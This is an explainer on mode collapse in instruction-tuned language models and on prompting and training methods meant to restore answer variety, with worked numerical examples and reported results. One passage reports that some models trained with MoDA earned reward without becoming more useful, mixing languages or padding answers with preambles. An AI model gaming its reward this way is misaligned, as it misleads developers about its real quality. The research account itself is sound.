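Verbalized sampling puts several answers into one response. Models do far worse when they have to produce the same variety across many separate calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* prompted GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. Swapping the percentages made the model switch to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When asked in a single call to state the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

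The study measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the first example, that is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. Across five such tasks, the error averaged 0.52 with a plain request for one answer per call. Corrective instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning left it between 0.43 and 0.52. When the model was asked to describe the distribution instead, the error was 0.03. The prompt had already stated the distribution, so the model only needed to repeat it, which makes the contrast less impressive than it looks.

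Survey questions are a harder test, since the model has to know how people answered. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 of the questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected, playing 100 characters with a specified age, race, sex, education, income and party. The combined answers had an error of 0.46 against the real results. A single request for the population's distribution, without characters, had an error of 0.22. When the researchers repeated some of the calls 50 times, the character gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Matching the characters to the actual respondents didn't help.

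Raising the temperature can't fix this. Reducing odds of more than a million to one to a 70/30 split would take a temperature of around 17, and OpenAI's limit is 2.

Post-training appears to cause much of the problem, but not all of it. In OLMo 2, the average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. The base models tested were also unreliable, and all of them failed on the tasks with five unequal options. A version of Qwen 2.5 that had received trillions more tokens of ordinary pre-training on code did no worse than its base model, so further training alone doesn't cause the loss. These results don't isolate the effect of RLHF, and Mistral's tuned model, which its developer says went through SFT without RLHF, showed the same decline.

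### When a better prompt is enough

Prompting works well when one person controls the request and can use several answers. A novelist can ask for ten plots and pick one. A researcher who needs only an estimate of public opinion can ask for the percentages, and a user who wants the case against a policy can ask for that. In these cases, the user can get around a narrow default by adding a sentence to the prompt, provided the model is still steerable.

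Verbalized sampling does much less for people who don't know that anything is missing. If a hundred people each type "Tell me a story", asking one of them to reword the request changes nothing for the other ninety-nine. A developer could run verbalized sampling automatically and have a program pick one of the five stories at random for each user. This would supply the randomness that separate calls lack, but the model would have to write five stories for every one that someone reads.

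Some simulations need an answer from each simulated person, so they can't use a single description of the whole population instead. In tests of GPT-4o on survey questions, varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the character description from call to call reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also matched the real differences better, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Varying the prompts added no cost, but a single description of the population was still much more accurate.

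The accuracy of a description depends on what the model knows. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions had a lower error than the simulated people (0.34 versus 0.49). But researchers can't check the accuracy in advance for populations without survey data, where they would most want the estimates.

If a model fails to give a view when explicitly asked, it may not have lost the view, and a different format may still elicit it. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained could often argue in prose for a position they would not select from two options. If forceful requests in several wordings also fail in prose, further prompting is unlikely to help, and only someone who can train the model can do much about it.

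## Changing training to keep more valid answers

Verbalized sampling and more specific requests help only the person who writes the prompt. To give every user a wider range of answers by default, a developer has to change the example answers, the objective or the reward used in training.

To compare the options, suppose the prompt is "Write a short story about a lost dog" and every answer is one of three kinds. In A, the dog comes home, in B, nobody ever finds it, and C breaks off halfway through.

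| | A: comes home | B: never found | C: breaks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories people write | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Starting model | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of raters who like it best | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Target of RLHF or DPO at β = 0.1 | 96.5% | 3.5% | Almost 0 |

The last row comes from the standard formula, which multiplies each starting probability by the raters' share raised to the power 1/β. Training gets rid of the broken stories, as it should. The 10% of raters who chose C presumably clicked carelessly. But training also nearly eliminates B, which 40% of raters liked best, so an ideal fix would bring back B without C.

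### Learning from many people's answers

The SFT data could include AI-written examples from more sources, which Schaffelder and Gatt found reduces the loss of variety. It could also include answers that many different people gave to the same prompt. SFT makes its examples more probable, so with enough of these answers the model should approach people's own proportions, here 60% A and 40% B.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this with the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match:

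C = Σ pᵢ²

C is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for the stories people write and 0.44 for the starting model, so the ratio of the model's C to people's is 0.85. A ratio below 1 means the model's stories are more varied than people's, and here the extra variety comes from broken stories. The RLHF target has a ratio of about 1.8, so it is too repetitive.

The paper proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(people ‖ model). If SFT brings that divergence down to 0.01, the gap can't exceed 0.1. With little data, the divergence may stay large, and then the bound doesn't guarantee a small gap.

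The experiments used four chat models with two to four billion parameters and people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but training on a small set of examples raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

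On programming problems, both Qwen models initially wrote more varied programs than humans did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level of variety. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, whereas the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

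A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model gives the same answers as people, because a model that wrote 40% A and 60% B would also have C = 0.52. The method also needs many human answers, and any later preference training will still move the model towards that training's own narrow target.

### Separating variety from the starting model

Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty, variety and closeness to the starting model, separate weights in a method they call soft preference learning. The policy now maximises

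average score + α H(π) + β Σ π(y | x) ln π₀(y | x)

where H(π) is the entropy. If p is the raters' share, the best policy is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. In the dog example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α to 0.2 gives 84% A, 16% B and 0.02% C. Raising α to 1 gives 53% A, 38% B and 9% C, which is close to the raters' split but also brings back the broken stories.

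The method also has a DPO version, which needs only a small change to the loss for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(α ln(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − β ln(π₀(chosen)/π₀(rejected)))

The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature for whole answers. An ordinary temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, and in a long answer one bad token can derail the rest. A temperature on whole answers doesn't change their order of probability, so the best one remains the most likely.

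Slocum and colleagues compared the two kinds of temperature by training a seven-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on HH-RLHF. They paired three measures of quality with three of variety. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with an ordinary temperature on all nine pairs, and on six of them it also beat every other sampling rule they tried. Quality still fell as α rose, but the text never became mostly nonsense.

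In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems and whenever the model had only one attempt. The extra variety from soft preference learning helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest school problems, it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. This advantage is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt.

The paper that introduced the term "preference collapse" proposes a related remedy, preference matching. It drops the pull towards the starting model and sets the weight on entropy to 1, so the target is the raters' split of 50% A, 40% B and 10% C. In experiments with OPT and Llama models, a version adapted to natural language improved the match with human preferences by 29% to 41% on the paper's measure. Some adaptation is probably unavoidable, because the plain objective gives every possible string some probability,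 and far more strings are gibberish than sensible stories.

### Giving all good answers the same target

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the ordinary objective has a more varied target. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers, the program picks the one that the starting model finds most likely, called the anchor z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

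r′(y) = r(z) + β(ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y))

and answers below the threshold keep their original reward. The less likely a good answer was at the start, the larger its bonus, and the bonus exactly cancels its disadvantage.

A scores 1.61 and B scores 1.39 on a scale where C scores 0. With a threshold of 1, A is the anchor and B's reward rises to 1.61 + 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.72. The target becomes 50% A and 50% B, with C's probability at about two in a hundred million. This is the result we wanted, provided the scores separate good answers from bad ones and the developer sets the threshold correctly.

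On the task of printing 1 or 2 at random, nearly every ordinary run settled on one number, while many runs with the new rewards printed both about equally often. The results for open-ended requests are less clear. Qwen3-1.7B gave about four different answers per prompt both before and after ordinary training. With the new rewards, it gave 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Quality, as scored by a separate reward model, and variety in wording both rose, but variety in meaning did not.

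A likely reason is that the method equalises individual texts rather than ideas, so a rewording of the same plot gets the same treatment as a new plot. A test on designing drug molecules is consistent with this. On one task, the new rewards produced slightly more high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569), but these were no more varied in overall structure.

For tasks with checkable answers, the main problem is the feedback loop that reinforces common answers most. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also derives this loop for a simplified learner. Sinha and colleagues counter it by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that rare correct answers get as much reinforcement overall as common ones. Training then aims to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward, and a KL penalty only shifts this target towards the starting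 model.

This works naturally when correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, but it is a poor fit for preference scores because their zero point is arbitrary. In the dog example, adding ten to all three scores would raise the share of broken stories from zero to about 30%.

### Rewarding answers that are both good and different

A developer can also reward variety directly by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. For example, a model might write six dog stories, with four of kind A, one of kind B and one of kind C. Each story's quality is represented by the raters' share, and its difference is the fraction of the other five stories that are of another kind.

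| Story | Quality | Difference | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

If the reward is the sum of quality and difference, a broken story (C) gets a higher reward than a good story of the common kind (A). DARLING, a method from 2025, multiplies the two, which gives C the lowest reward. B's bonus shrinks as it becomes more common, so without a KL penalty the model in this example would end up writing about 56% A, 44% B and no C. A related method, DivPO, encourages variety by using DPO preference pairs that favor rare, high-quality answers over common, low-quality ones.

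*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to play several numbered roles. The model receives six copies of a prompt, each with an instruction such as "You are role 3". A reward model scores the six answers, and an embedding model measures how much each differs from the one most similar to it. An answer earns a bonus for being different only if its quality passes a threshold based on how well the original model answered the same prompt. Without a role number, the model gives a single standard answer.

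When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model trained with MoDA named 40 different shades, while the original Qwen3-8B named 18. Across four creative and scientific tasks, MoDA raised average variety in meaning from 0.164 to 0.419, compared with 0.271 for DivPO and 0.312 for the better of two DARLING runs. However, the tests put role numbers in every model's prompt, and only the MoDA model had been trained with them.

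One published example shows how much an embedding measure can miss. When asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The six roles named six different books, but four of them had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

The effect on quality was mixed. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but most of that gain came from two tests on which the original model had scored unusually low. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the average rose by only one point, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. The model's quality score on NoveltyBench also dropped, from 4.90 to 3.39.

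Models also sometimes learned to earn the reward without becoming more useful. Some mixed languages until the researchers added a penalty for it, and one based on GLM-4-9B padded its answers with preambles. Rewarding only difference, with no quality threshold, produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

### Setting how often each view appears

For contested questions, a developer may want to decide the mix of views directly. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

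J(π) − λ × KL(p_π ‖ q)

Here q is the mix the developer wants, p_π is the mix the model expresses, and λ sets how strongly training enforces it. At the optimum, each view's share is

p\*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−w) × q(s)^w, where w = λ/(λ + β)

Let A be the hopeful view and B the bleak one, with an even split requested between them. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, w is about 0.91 and the target is 58% A and 42% B. As β approaches zero, ordinary RLHF eliminates B, but this method keeps it at 44%.

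Dierking and colleagues prove that the penalty changes only the balance between views. Within each view, answers keep the proportions RLHF would have given them. If every hopeful story has the dog scratching at the back door on Christmas Eve without the penalty, every hopeful story will still have that scene with it.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one AI judge to decide which questions involve the chosen dimension and another to place each answer on a seven-point scale. Two training runs tested it on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. Each rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target mix of answers on another.

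In the first run, the share of default answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the target mix on attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded share rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The two aims partly conflicted in the second run because many questions involved both dimensions. These results measure which views the model expressed, not how well it argued for them. No one has yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

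The practical version also pools answers across questions. A model could meet an even target by always favouring hierarchy at work and always opposing it at home, so someone who asked the same question many times might still get only one view. Neither target gave any weight to the neutral midpoint of the scale. In the second run, neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%, which a developer who values balanced answers would count as a loss.

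### Deciding which differences to protect

Each method defines, at least implicitly, when two answers count as different. Soft preference learning and reward rescaling count any two texts as different, so they preserve the choice between "big" and "large" as readily as the choice between two story endings. In MoDA, the definition depends on which texts an embedding model separates, and in stance-distribution matching it depends on a scale that someone has to choose.

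The eight task types of Jain and colleagues are a reasonable starting point. In their sampling method, a model first classifies the prompt by task type, then receives an instruction naming the kind of difference wanted. They warn that a model seeking variety in the wrong place could misrepresent historical events. A developer could use the same classification in training and give a bonus for variety only where the task calls for it.

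These training changes must exclude all requests for help with serious harm. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to refuse or to give instructions for a nerve agent, and 95% of raters prefer the refusal. A policy that matched the raters would give the instructions once in every 20 requests, while one that met the ordinary target at β = 0.1 would give them about once in six trillion. The same amplification that removes sad dog stories also makes refusals reliable. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that its method could produce more varied but unsafe answers, and none of its 11 benchmarks measures refusals.

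Contested questions are harder because no mix of answers is neutral. In the earlier example about income inequality, giving each position an equal share would mean that 25% of the answers favoured lower taxes on the wealthy, although only 10% of people did. Matching the public's views instead would require choosing which public to match. On factual questions, either rule could lead the model to repeat a popular mistake. Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose the target mix. A developer who sets one should probably publish it, as Anthropic has done with its default on abortion, so that users can object.

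### Choosing a method

| What the developer wants | Method | Target for A / B / C | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variety of human answers | SFT on many people's answers | 60 / 40 / 0 | 4 billion parameters |
| More variety, still led by the raters | Soft preference learning, α = 0.2 | 84 / 16 / 0.02 | 7 billion |
| The raters' own split | Preference matching | 50 / 40 / 10 | 7 billion |
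| Every good answer equally often | Reward rescaling | 50 / 50 / almost 0 | 3 billion |
| Several different answers on demand | MoDA | Depends on the role | 9 billion |
| A chosen mix of views | Stance-distribution matching | 58 / 42 / almost 0 | 8 billion |

If the problem is a single habit, such as overusing one name, editing the data or reward behind it is simpler than any of these methods. For stories, I expect a bonus with a quality threshold to be the most useful, because it can compare ideas rather than texts.

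Reward rescaling suits tasks where a program can check the answers, since the threshold is then obvious. All of these tests used small models. Given Springer and colleagues' results on model size, a gain at eight billion parameters may not carry over to the models most people use.
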